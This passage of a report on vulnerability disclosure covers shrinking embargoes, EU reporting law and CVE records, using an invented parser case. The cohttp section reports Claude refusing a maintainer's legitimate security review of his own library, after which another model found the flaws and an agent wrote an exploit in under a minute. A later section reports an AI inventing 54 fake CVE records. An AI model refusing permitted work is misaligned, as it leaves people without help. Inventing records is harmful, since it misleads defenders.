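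| Anthropic | Report to the maintainer | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if critical or high severity and 45 otherwise | 14 days on request under the new policy | 7 days, with 7 more on request |
| OpenAI | None | None | Not applicable | May publish without consent |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Anthropic gives maintainers longer for less serious flaws. This helps a small project decide what to fix first, but the reporter and maintainer may disagree about how serious a flaw is, in which case Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating.

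None of these policies bind an independent researcher. She should state her deadline in the first report as a calendar date, so that nobody has to work out when the disclosure period began. If two finders report the same flaw with different deadlines, maintainers in practice have to meet the earlier one, because one finder's promise of secrecy does not restrict the other.

### Why embargoes protect less than they did

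An embargo protects users only while attackers don't find the flaw themselves and the parties do nothing that reveals it. AI has made both conditions harder to rely on.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different parties are finding the same flaws more often as models improve. A deadline that made sense when rediscovery was rare may no longer make sense. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a particular flaw on their own. Over a three-month embargo, the chance is about 6%. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, it reaches about 66% over three months, compared with 30% for a one-month embargo. The real percentages surely differ between a popular web server and an obscure PDF library.

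A shorter deadline reduces this risk only if the provider fixes the flaw sooner. If the finder publishes on day 30 and no fix exists, every attacker can learn of the flaw. Vendors raised this concern when Project Zero consulted them, and it is the main reason the team is shortening its deadline in steps. The vendors also warned that a company facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it, or might fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others.

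The fix can also reveal the flaw, as in the Unstructured case, and AI models can now do much of the work of comparing old and new code. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears. Project Zero therefore stopped keeping the details private for 30 days after a patch, as the delay could give users a false sense of security.

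#### The cohttp case

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how quickly this can happen. Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, the trading firm Jane Street privately reported a path traversal flaw to him. The flaw was the same type as docparse's, and someone had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Before examining the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the library handled file paths. Claude refused because of its security restrictions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws, and his agent wrote a working exploit for a local server in under a minute.

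He then proposed the fix publicly on GitHub for other developers to review, a review that would normally take a few days. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests containing encoded path traversal sequences. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public repositories for security fixes.

The timing is suggestive, but the evidence is one maintainer's reading of one server's logs. Automated scanners try path traversal against websites all the time, and Madhavapeddy does not compare the number of requests with the number on an ordinary day or report a successful attack. The case is also weak evidence about strict embargoes, because the fix was already public when the requests arrived. If he and a few reviewers had worked in a private copy of the repository, outsiders would not have seen the fix.

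In his own experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the agent needed only a rough idea of the kind of flaw to look for. An attacker could get that from a mailing-list question or an oddly named commit. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), thought this speed looked incompatible with existing open-source embargoes.

#### The wider evidence

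Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they discover. According to *M-Trends 2026*, an earlier Google report cited by Madhavapeddy, the average time between a patch and the first exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to below zero in 2024. It is now minus seven days, which means that attackers start, on average, a week before the patch comes out.

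That average covers only exploited flaws, so it does not mean that attackers reach a typical flaw before the maintainers do. It also cannot show how much of the decline is due to AI, since the decline began before today's models existed. Attackers who exploit a flaw before it is patched did not learn of it from the patch, so the figure is better evidence for fixing flaws quickly than for worrying about what a patch reveals.

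Two of Madhavapeddy's other examples involve tools that data teams use. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a Python notebook program, nine hours after its advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit. They took 20 hours to try one in Langflow, a tool for building AI pipelines. An operator that checks advisories once a week would have missed both.

Repairs have not sped up to match. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some may have been wrong. But some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic gave those projects another 30 days instead of publishing the flaws. Since Anthropic has struggled to enforce a 90-day limit, it may find a 30-day limit even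 harder to enforce, particularly with volunteers.

After a maintainer patches a shared component, downstream products still have to include the fix. Tim Willis of Project Zero, writing before the latest change of policy, called this delay the "upstream patch gap" (Willis, 2025). During the gap, users of those products have nothing to install, while attackers can already study the fix. Operators that rely on hosted services or bundled libraries are in this position whenever one of their suppliers is slow to include a fix.

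### What should replace the old embargo

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. It was based on a two-month effort to fix two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, describes the five stages:

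1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A software distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, and a security company might write filters that block attacks.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA, White House offices and international partners.
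4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators to install it.

The maintainers decide who gets early access. OpenAI suggests that they consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. It also suggests that they treat comparable organisations alike. Each organisation receives only what it needs for its part of the work. The parties reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, if attackers exploit it, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs are increasing the danger to users. OpenAI has not decided how long the process should last and has asked maintainers and operators for their views.

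Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, put more emphasis on people. Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs a process driven by people and trust, however quickly AI can find and exploit flaws.

The PHP flaws offer evidence for both sides of that argument. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that one of them dated back to a security audit in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because the options might break existing programs, create new ways to crash a server, or force changes in many third-party extensions. An AI model could have drafted each option in minutes, but the team would still have had to choose between them. But this careful process left the flaw open for about two years. The PHP Foundation then had to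 publish information earlier than planned, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October.

Madhavapeddy wants open-source security processes to change more fundamentally, because an attacker's agent needs so little information. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument as a call for faster patching and releases. Google can do this with Chrome because it sends updates directly to users' browsers. As Madhavapeddy acknowledges, OCaml's developers don't control the machines that run their software. They can publish a fix within an hour, but a company may still take a month to install it.

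The disagreement is mainly about how long a flaw can stay secret once several organisations know about it. OpenAI's plan depends on secrecy lasting while maintainers tell a growing number of companies and governments. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that one careless hint could end that secrecy, and OpenAI accepts that limited details can reveal a flaw. Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about the period after a patch. Anthropic still withholds full technical details for 30 days to give users time to update, while Project Zero no longer thinks such a delay protects them. CERT/CC defends its 45-day deadline by arguing that large organisations already find it difficult to meet and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help.

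Some of these differences come from the software each organisation has in mind. Most PHP websites cannot be switched off for a week, so their owners benefit from time to prepare. Many data pipelines run in batches, and their operators can often stop parsing new files for a few days without much harm, keeping the crawled files to process later. Early notice is useful to these operators even before a patch exists, and the embargo can be short because they do not need weeks of testing before they are safe. Hosted ingestion services are more like PHP websites, since their customers expect documents back within seconds.

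For a small parser library, it therefore seems best to write and review the fix privately, tell the few organisations that protect many others, and publish the release and the advisory together. A maintainer should avoid leaving a fix in the public repository for days before the release, because it is no longer secret once it is there.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

A finder's deadline is set by policy, but some companies also have legal deadlines for reporting to the authorities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, adopted in October 2024, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. Under the adopted text, its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements on 11 December 2027. This description follows that text, so a company should check the current consolidated version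 for amendments before relying on it.

Article 14 requires a manufacturer to report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product. The regulation defines this as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's harmless test therefore does not trigger the duty, and neither does a serious flaw that nobody is known to have attacked. The manufacturer reports through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three steps:

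- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, it sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any measures that it or its users can take. This limit has nothing to do with the CVE Program's 72 hours for assigning an ID.
- Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the security update, and the attacker, if it knows anything about them.

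The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how they can protect themselves. A similar duty covers severe incidents that affect the security of a product, such as an attacker breaking into the system that builds its releases. The final report on such an incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification. These duties also apply to products that companies put on the market before December 2027.

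While the EU was negotiating the law, many security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that the 24-hour rule would put details of unpatched flaws in the hands of many government bodies, where attackers could steal them or governments could use them for surveillance. The final text lets the national response team that receives a report delay sharing it when there are justified security reasons, including an ongoing coordinated disclosure. This reduces the risk, but the manufacturer must still send the report, and the reporting platform becomes a tempting target for attackers.

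#### Flaws in other people's components

Companies often find flaws in libraries they didn't write. Under Article 13(6) of the regulation, a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, including an open-source project. If the manufacturer has written its own fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. These duties apply from the later start date, December 2027.

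The regulation could help projects like docparse considerably, since a company could no longer fix its own copy and keep quiet. But two volunteers could also receive the same report from 50 companies at once, because the regulation does not require the companies to coordinate first.

#### Open-source projects

The regulation generally doesn't cover volunteers who publish free software without making money from it, because this isn't a commercial activity. They therefore don't have to file a report within 24 hours. A business that sells a product containing their library is responsible for the whole product, including the library. A company that sells a paid edition of its own open-source software, as LiteLLM does, is much more likely to count as a manufacturer.

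The regulation has a separate category, with lighter duties, for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they take part in developing the software, and authorities cannot fine them for breaking the rules. The article that sets out these duties also applies from December 2027.

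#### Hosted services and datasets

The regulation covers a hosted service only if it is part of a product. This means that the manufacturer designed the remote processing, or had someone design it under the manufacturer's responsibility, and that the product would lose one of its functions without it. If a company sells a scanning program that sends each page to the company's own server for conversion, the regulation covers both the program and the server. It generally doesn't cover a stand-alone website where customers upload PDFs.

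The regulation does not clearly cover datasets. It defines software as computer code, and a table of documents or images is not code in the ordinary sense. A training corpus sold on its own is therefore probably not a product with digital elements. A loading script supplied with the corpus might be one, and a dataset built into a commercial program would be part of that program. These rules give operators no clear duty to report a poisoned dataset, although the damage may last longer than that from a faulty parser.

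### Other duties that reach data pipelines

The EU's NIS2 directive may still require a hosted service to report an attack. The directive covers cloud providers and certain other organisations, generally of medium size or larger. Its reporting duty applies to significant incidents, so an unexploited flaw does not trigger it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can also apply to pipelines, because crawled text and customers' documents often contain personal data. An attacker who can read or alter such data may have caused a personal data breach.

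| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product | An actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours; 72 hours; 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product | A severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the 72-hour notification |
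| NIS2 | Cloud providers and other covered organisations | A significant incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the 72-hour notification |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how the personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible |

A company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf, as labelling firms and ingestion services often do, must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then decides whether to notify the authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed creating a single entry point for several kinds of incident report and extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours for a narrower set of breaches. Companies should check whether these changes have become law before including them in an incident plan.

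The 24-hour and 72-hour limits start when an organisation becomes aware of an attack or a breach, so it should record when and from whom it learned of one. Neither limit requires the organisation to publish technical details, so it can notify an authority within 24 hours and keep the flaw private until a fix is ready.

### The docparse timeline

The researcher set a 90-day deadline in her first message to the maintainers. The table shows how the case proceeds if nobody sees an attack, and how it changes if operator A finds evidence of one on day 20.

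| Day | No attack seen | Attack discovered on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the flaw and names day 90 as the latest publication date | The same |
| 5 | The maintainers reply and reproduce the problem | The same |
| 14 | A and B accept the embargo and receive the details; A stops docparse from writing to its scheduler's folder | The same |
| 20 | The maintainers test the patch privately on a large set of PDFs | A finds a PDF, crawled a month earlier, that used the flaw on its machines. It stops parsing, keeps the evidence, and tells the maintainers and the researcher. They agree on a seven-day limit. |
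| 21 | Testing continues | The maintainers warn B, which stops accepting PDFs |
| 22 | Testing continues | The maintainers release version 2.7 and the advisory, which mentions the attack |
| 27 | B finishes testing the patch on its own documents | The latest day for publishing a fix or a workaround |
| 40 | The maintainers release version 2.7 and the advisory; A and B install the fix and notify the people who use their data | Already public |
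| 90 | The latest publication date, no longer needed | No longer relevant |

If there is no attack, the maintainers publish well before the deadline because the fix is simple and A and B are ready. Day 40 would also fall within CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. If Anthropic had reported the flaw under its 2027 policy and rated it high severity, the maintainers would have needed the 14-day extension.

When A finds the attack, the maintainers have to accept a less thoroughly tested patch, because a release that fails on a few unusual PDFs does less harm than leaving everyone else exposed to an attacker who already knows the flaw. If the patch is not ready by day 27, they can still publish the restricted-account workaround from the researcher's report.

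The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty may not apply to any of the parties in this case. The maintainers are unpaid volunteers, A uses docparse internally, B runs a stand-alone service, and C does not sell its annotation tool. But suppose another company sells a document-search program in the EU that contains docparse, and learns of the attack from A on day 20. On a literal reading of Article 14, it would have to send an early warning by day 21 and a fuller notification by day 23. If it shipped version 2.7 to its customers on day 24, its final report would be due by day 38.

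A has to consider its own duties separately. If the attacker could have read personal data in the crawled documents, the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline would run from when A became aware of the breach. That could be day 20, or later if A first has to establish whether the malicious PDF exposed any data.

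## Getting an identifier and writing the database record

The docparse maintainers need a CVE ID before day 40, when they plan to publish their fix and advisory. The record that goes with the ID has to be accurate, because many operators will never read the advisory and rely instead on scanners that compare published records with a list of installed packages. A scanner won't raise an alert if the record has the wrong package or version.

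### Who assigns the ID

The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID, which the CVE Program calls "first refusal" (4.2.1). For a company's product, that CNA is often the company itself. If it doesn't assign an ID, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

For a public flaw, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses, doesn't respond, or has already announced that it doesn't assign IDs for such flaws, a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, decides whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A public flaw should therefore get an ID within about six days if the Root hears about the refusal promptly.

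No such time limit applies to a flaw that is still private. If the CNA thinks there is no vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute procedure. If the CNA agrees there is one but chooses not to assign it an identifier, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE.

Since August 2026, a CNA also effectively gives up its right of first refusal if people can request an ID only under terms that restrict assignment or publication (3.2.4.2). This helps a finder whose only route to a supplier is a bounty programme that forbids publication.

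Many small libraries fall outside the scope of every supplier CNA, so a CNA of last resort may have to assign the ID. These CNAs often have to decide with incomplete technical information, as Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program's July forum, and they depend on busy suppliers to check it. They also need not notify a supplier that is not a CNA (2.4.3), so a volunteer maintainer could first learn of a flaw from its public record. A finder who requests an ID this way should still contact the maintainers directly.

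The docparse maintainers have an easier option, because GitHub is a CNA and assigns IDs for vulnerabilities in open-source projects on its platform when their maintainers ask. They can request an ID through their private draft advisory and use that ID in messages to A and B during the embargo.

Products that share vulnerable code share one ID (4.2.13) because they all need the same repair. If every product containing docparse had its own ID, an operator that had fixed one might not realise that another had the same flaw. A CNA that can't tell whether two products share the code should assign separate IDs. If a supplier finds a flaw in a component it uses, and both the supplier and the component's maker are CNAs, the supplier must notify the maker and let the maker assign the ID first (4.2.16.6).

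Some CNAs have made the opposite mistake and put several flaws under one ID. The CVE Program's board minutes for 5 August 2026 describe a CNA that did this to cope with rising volumes. Board members worried that it would disrupt security tools, which need to track each flaw separately. On 2 September the board began preparing a rule change to require, rather than recommend, one vulnerability per ID and to strengthen penalties for CNAs that don't comply.

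A CNA can assign an ID before a fix exists. The CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the flaw and must do so within 72 (4.5.1). The record must cite a public source other than itself, so the docparse advisory must come out before or with the record.

### The frontier AI pilot

AI companies now find flaws in hundreds of projects that have no CNA. In 2026 the CVE Program designed a six-month pilot to let some of these companies assign IDs to flaws in other people's software. A participant has to follow three steps before assigning one:

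1. Check whether the supplier is a CNA or appears by name in another CNA's published scope. If so, the participant must not assign an ID.
2. Check whether the product's security policy names a CNA. If it does, the participant must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
3. Tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA itself, the participant can assign an ID and publish the record after 72 hours, unless another CNA has already done so.

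The participant must also provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate the finding, and state the CWE type and the range of affected releases. It should suggest a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. The program recommends that participants focus on widely used products, including those that have no CNA, an unresponsive supplier or a discontinued bug bounty. Much open-source data software has fit that description since huntr stopped accepting reports about it.

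The 72-hour limit seems short for volunteers. The docparse maintainers took five days to reply to the researcher, so a participant could have published the record before they had read the report. The pilot's requirements to notify maintainers before disclosure and to avoid exposing unpatched flaws where possible should discourage this, but the terms don't specify which requirement takes priority.

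The program's published terms do not name any participants. Several AI companies are CNAs, including OpenAI, which assigns IDs for its own products and services, but this doesn't mean they have joined the pilot. In *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Callahan (2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 and treats this as a change in how the industry handles AI discoveries. But Anthropic's scope, as Callahan describes it, covers only software that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes, so it cannot assign IDs to the thousands of flaws it has found in other software.

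AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find flaws, has a similar limit, according to CyberScoop's *NATO and an AI startup can now name and track software vulnerabilities*. The security company HiddenLayer has had a wider role since December 2023. It announced in *Underscoring commitment to elevating Security for AI standards* (2023) that it can assign IDs to previously unknown vulnerabilities, and it did so under the ordinary rules.

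The CVE Program's board has described the pilot as a limited trial that leaves those rules unchanged. On 19 August it asked a small group to examine how AI-assisted discovery affects CNA scopes, duplicate findings and credit. Credit could become contentious if several companies' models find the same flaw in the same week.

### A real record, field by field

NVIDIA's NeMo Curator is a tool for filtering, cleaning and deduplicating training data. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23307* (2025) describes a flaw in NeMo Curator that let an attacker run code through a malicious file.

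| Field | Entry | What an operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Reserved 14 January 2025; published 26 August 2025 | When the flaw became public. CNAs can reserve numbers in advance, so the first date may not show when NVIDIA learned of it. |
| Assigner | NVIDIA | The supplier numbered its own flaw |
| Product | "NVIDIA NeMo Curator", on Windows, Linux and macOS | The product's name, but no package identifier |
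| Affected versions | "All versions prior to Curator 25.07"; default status "unaffected" | Clear to a person, but not to a scanner |
| Type of flaw | CWE-94, code injection | The general kind of mistake |
| Description | A malicious file could allow code injection, which might lead to code execution and data tampering | The danger, but not the file format or the faulty function |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score of 7.8 (high) | NVIDIA's rating and the assumptions behind it |
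| References | NVIDIA's bulletin, the US database's page and the CVE record itself | Where to find the fix |
| How found | "UNKNOWN" | Nothing |
| Added by CISA | Exploitation "none"; automatable "no"; technical impact "total" | CISA knew of no attacks, but a successful one would give full control |

A record can state the affected versions correctly and still fail when a scanner reads it. NVIDIA wrote the range as a sentence, although the format has a separate field for the first unaffected version. A scanner that follows the format strictly would look for a release named "All versions prior to Curator 25.07", find none, and apply the default, "unaffected", to every version.

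NIST corrected this in its own database. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23307* (2025), a copy of NIST's entry kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has a standard product name and a field that marks every version before 25.07 as vulnerable. But the security company AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-23307)* misstates the range as "25.07 and earlier", which includes the version it recommends as the fix.

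The severity score also needs care. NVIDIA assumed that the attacker already has local access and a basic account on the machine. But a pipeline might pass NeMo Curator files from strangers' websites. If those files can trigger the flaw, the attacker needs no account, and the same formula gives 9.8. An operator can't tell from the record whether they can, because NVIDIA didn't state which kind of file is dangerous.

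### Records that misled

#### Apache Tika

Apache Tika extracts text from many file formats. In August 2025 the Apache Software Foundation published CVE-2025-54988 for a flaw in how Tika handled forms inside PDFs. These forms contain XML, a text format that can refer to outside files and web addresses. Tika followed these references, so an attacker could use a crafted PDF to read files on the machine running Tika or send requests to internal servers.

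The record listed Tika's PDF module as the affected package because the malicious file enters there. But the faulty code and its fix were in another package, `tika-core`. An operator could upgrade the PDF module, see the alert disappear, and still be vulnerable because `tika-core` was out of date. The record also did not cover older 1.x installations, which kept the PDF parser in `tika-parsers`.

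In December 2025 Apache published a second record, CVE-2025-66516, which covered the same vulnerability and added the missing packages. For more than three months before that, some operators had good reason to think they were safe. The usual remedy is to correct the original record, since different IDs are supposed to identify different vulnerabilities. However, a new ID probably reached more people. An operator that had closed the case in August might have missed a correction to the old record, but its scanner would report the new one as a new problem.

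A record for a library should name the package that contains the faulty code and any package through which an attacker can reach it. The finder can help by testing each combination of old and new package versions, since maintainers who always upgrade everything together may not notice that the combinations behave differently.

#### Apache Parquet

The Parquet record identified the right module but made the danger look greater than it was. In April 2025 Apache published the record for CVE-2025-30065, a flaw in `parquet-avro`, a Java module for reading Parquet files. The record listed arbitrary code execution as the impact and gave the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 10 out of 10. Parquet is so common in data work that this looked like an emergency for almost every pipeline.

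F5 Labs, the research group of the security company F5, then found that a crafted file could make the program create a Java object and pass it one piece of text, but couldn't directly run code supplied by the attacker. To do damage, the attacker needed a class that was already available to the program and did something harmful when the program created an object from it. F5 Labs considered this difficult in practice. It released a tool that makes a vulnerable program send a harmless web request, so that operators can test their systems.

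In May, Apache published a second record, CVE-2025-46762, because the first fix had left some risky classes available. Apache also narrowed the scope further, stating that only two of the module's three ways of representing data make a program vulnerable. A Python pipeline that reads Parquet through the PyArrow library doesn't use the Java module, although a careless search for "Parquet" would flag it.

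The score of 10 had some basis. A CVSS base score describes how bad an attack could be under reasonable worst-case conditions, and a harmful class could exist in somebody's installation. But the first record omitted those conditions, which operators needed to know to decide whether to stop a pipeline immediately. Operators who used the Java module to read other people's Parquet files still had good reason to upgrade quickly.

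#### Records of flaws that did not exist

Other records have described flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that an AI system had invented 54 of them. The records still reached the US government's database, and one of the 55 had a severity score of 10. Constantin warned that AI coding agents were especially likely to be misled by such records. An agent told to repair every critical flaw might rewrite working code because of an unchecked record.

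### Comparing the databases

A CVE record does not show an organisation what to fix first, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at the CVE Program's forum. Other databases copy the record and add product names, exact versions or evidence of attacks.

| Database | Who runs it | What it adds | Main limit for a data pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | MITRE, with CISA's sponsorship | The common ID and the CNA's own record | Quality depends on the CNA |
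| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | NIST | Standard product names, version ranges and sometimes its own severity score | NIST no longer processes every record |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Package names, affected and fixed versions, and automatic alerts to projects | Covers packages better than hosted services |
| OSV | Google | Exact versions and code changes, in one format for many open-source sources | Mostly open-source software |
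| European Union Vulnerability Database | ENISA | An EU identifier, information on exploitation and advisories from European response teams | Relies heavily on other databases' records |
| GCVE | CIRCL | IDs from independent numbering authorities, and labels for AI-written content | Fewer tools support it than CVE |
| AVID's database | AVID | Flaws in named models and datasets | Narrow scope, and few ordinary parser bugs |
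| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | Methods of attacking AI systems, with case studies | Does not list individual software flaws |

For a Python or Java library, GitHub's database and OSV are usually the most useful. Both use the package manager's name for the library, so a tool can match it without needing a rule that "NeMo Curator" and `nemo-curator` are the same thing. OSV can also list the code changes that introduced and fixed a flaw. If labelling firm C knows which version of the docparse repository its engineer copied from, it can use those changes to check whether its copy has the flaw.

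GitHub reviews advisories for packages in the ecosystems it supports and sends alerts based on the ones it has reviewed. It also imports many records without review. These don't trigger alerts, so an operator may not be alerted to a flaw even if GitHub has a page for it.

CIRCL set up GCVE as an alternative to CVE. According to CyberScoop, several competing databases appeared after April 2025, when a last-minute contract extension kept the CVE Program from shutting down. GCVE lets numbering authorities assign IDs without a central body and supports existing CVE IDs. For example, CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23307 (GCVE-0-2025-23307)* (2025) lists the NeMo Curator flaw under both numbers. More databases make it less likely that one funding decision will interrupt the whole system, but operators have to match more identifiers.

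GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) also defines an optional label for disclosing AI's role in a record. A publisher can state whether AI assisted a human analyst, substantially enriched the content or generated it, and whether a person reviewed the result fully, partly or not at all. The label can apply to the whole record or to one field, such as the description. An honest label might have helped with the 54 invented flaws, but someone careless enough to publish them could also leave it out.

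Operators can use ATLAS to work out what an attacker might do after getting into a pipeline, such as poisoning the training data, and AVID to identify an unsafe dataset or model, but neither specifies which version of docparse to install.

### NIST's cut in enrichment

NIST used to add a product name, a version range, a type of flaw and a severity score to nearly every CVE record, work that it calls enrichment. In April 2026 it announced that it could no longer keep up, because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now gives priority to three groups of records:

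- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order, such as operating systems, web browsers and network security tools

Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. People can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record.

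The CNAs' workload is still growing. They published 48,171 records in 2025, and Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, forecast 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). AI is probably only part of the reason. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific CNAs had sped up measurably in the previous 18 months, and that the growth rate had already increased in October 2022. A person still has to judge most reports before they become CVE records, so a surge in discoveries may take time to appear in these counts.

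The cut makes mistakes in the original records for machine-learning libraries more likely to remain. NIST turned NVIDIA's sentence about NeMo Curator into a version range that a scanner could use. If NVIDIA published the same record today, NIST might not add that range unless the federal government used the tool or attackers had exploited the flaw. A small parser is even less likely to qualify, although it may process millions of files from unknown sources.

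A scanner that depends only on the NVD may therefore miss a flaw that GitHub or OSV describes accurately. Operators should ask their scanner's supplier which databases the scanner uses and how it handles records with no product name. They should not assume that a missing severity score means low severity, since the CVE Program's rules don't require a CNA to provide a score.

In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the database, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek answered in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that the wider CVE system needs structural changes. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. But Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts noted the plan did not address software identifiers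 and that CISA had not released the baseline figures for measuring progress.

### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri's 2025 study gives a rough idea of how much of the CVE list concerns AI. His AI agents proposed a category for each of about 128,000 records and criticised the proposals. They also sorted the adversarial flaws using NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
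|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain: ordinary flaws in software used for AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: flaws that involve attacks on a model or its data | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two thirds of the AI-related records describe ordinary software flaws, which supports the view that existing disclosure methods can handle much of the problem. Adversarial flaws began to appear more often in 2024, but some attack types in NIST's classification remained rare in the records.

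The count probably misses many flaws that matter to data pipelines. Maugeri recommended that later studies add sources such as the full advisories, because CVE records often contain too little detail. A record for a PDF parser usually doesn't mention AI, so a system that reads only the record probably wouldn't classify it as AI-related. The flaws in Tika and docparse could each expose a training pipeline without being counted in either AI category.

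### The docparse record

GitHub assigns the docparse flaw an ID that begins with CVE-1900, a prefix the CVE Program reserves for invented examples. The maintainers write the record themselves and assume NIST will not improve it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-1900-10001 |
| Package | `pkg:pypi/docparse` |
| Affected versions | From 2.0, up to but not including 2.7; all others unaffected |
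| Type of flaw | CWE-22, path traversal |
| Faulty function | `unpack_attachments` |
| Description | docparse unpacks PDF attachments without checking their names. An attacker can use a crafted PDF to overwrite any file that docparse has permission to write. |
| Severity | 7.5 (high), CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N |
| Solution | Upgrade to 2.7, then check the files that docparse could write to since the installation of 2.0 or later |
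| Workaround | Run docparse under an account that can write only to its working folder |
| Reference | The maintainers' advisory |
| Credit | The researcher, by name, in the credits field |

The severity entry lists eight judgements about an attack. For a library, the CVSS guidance is to assume a reasonable worst-case use, which here is a service that accepts PDFs over the internet.

| Judgement | Value | Number in the formula |
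|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can send the PDF remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: the attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None: the service opens the PDF automatically | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged: the harm stays within the same security boundary | Selects the simpler formula |
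| Confidentiality (C) | None: the flaw does not itself reveal files | 0 |
| Integrity (I) | High: the attacker can overwrite important files | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | None: the maintainers do not count a shutdown as a direct effect | 0 |

The formula first combines the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

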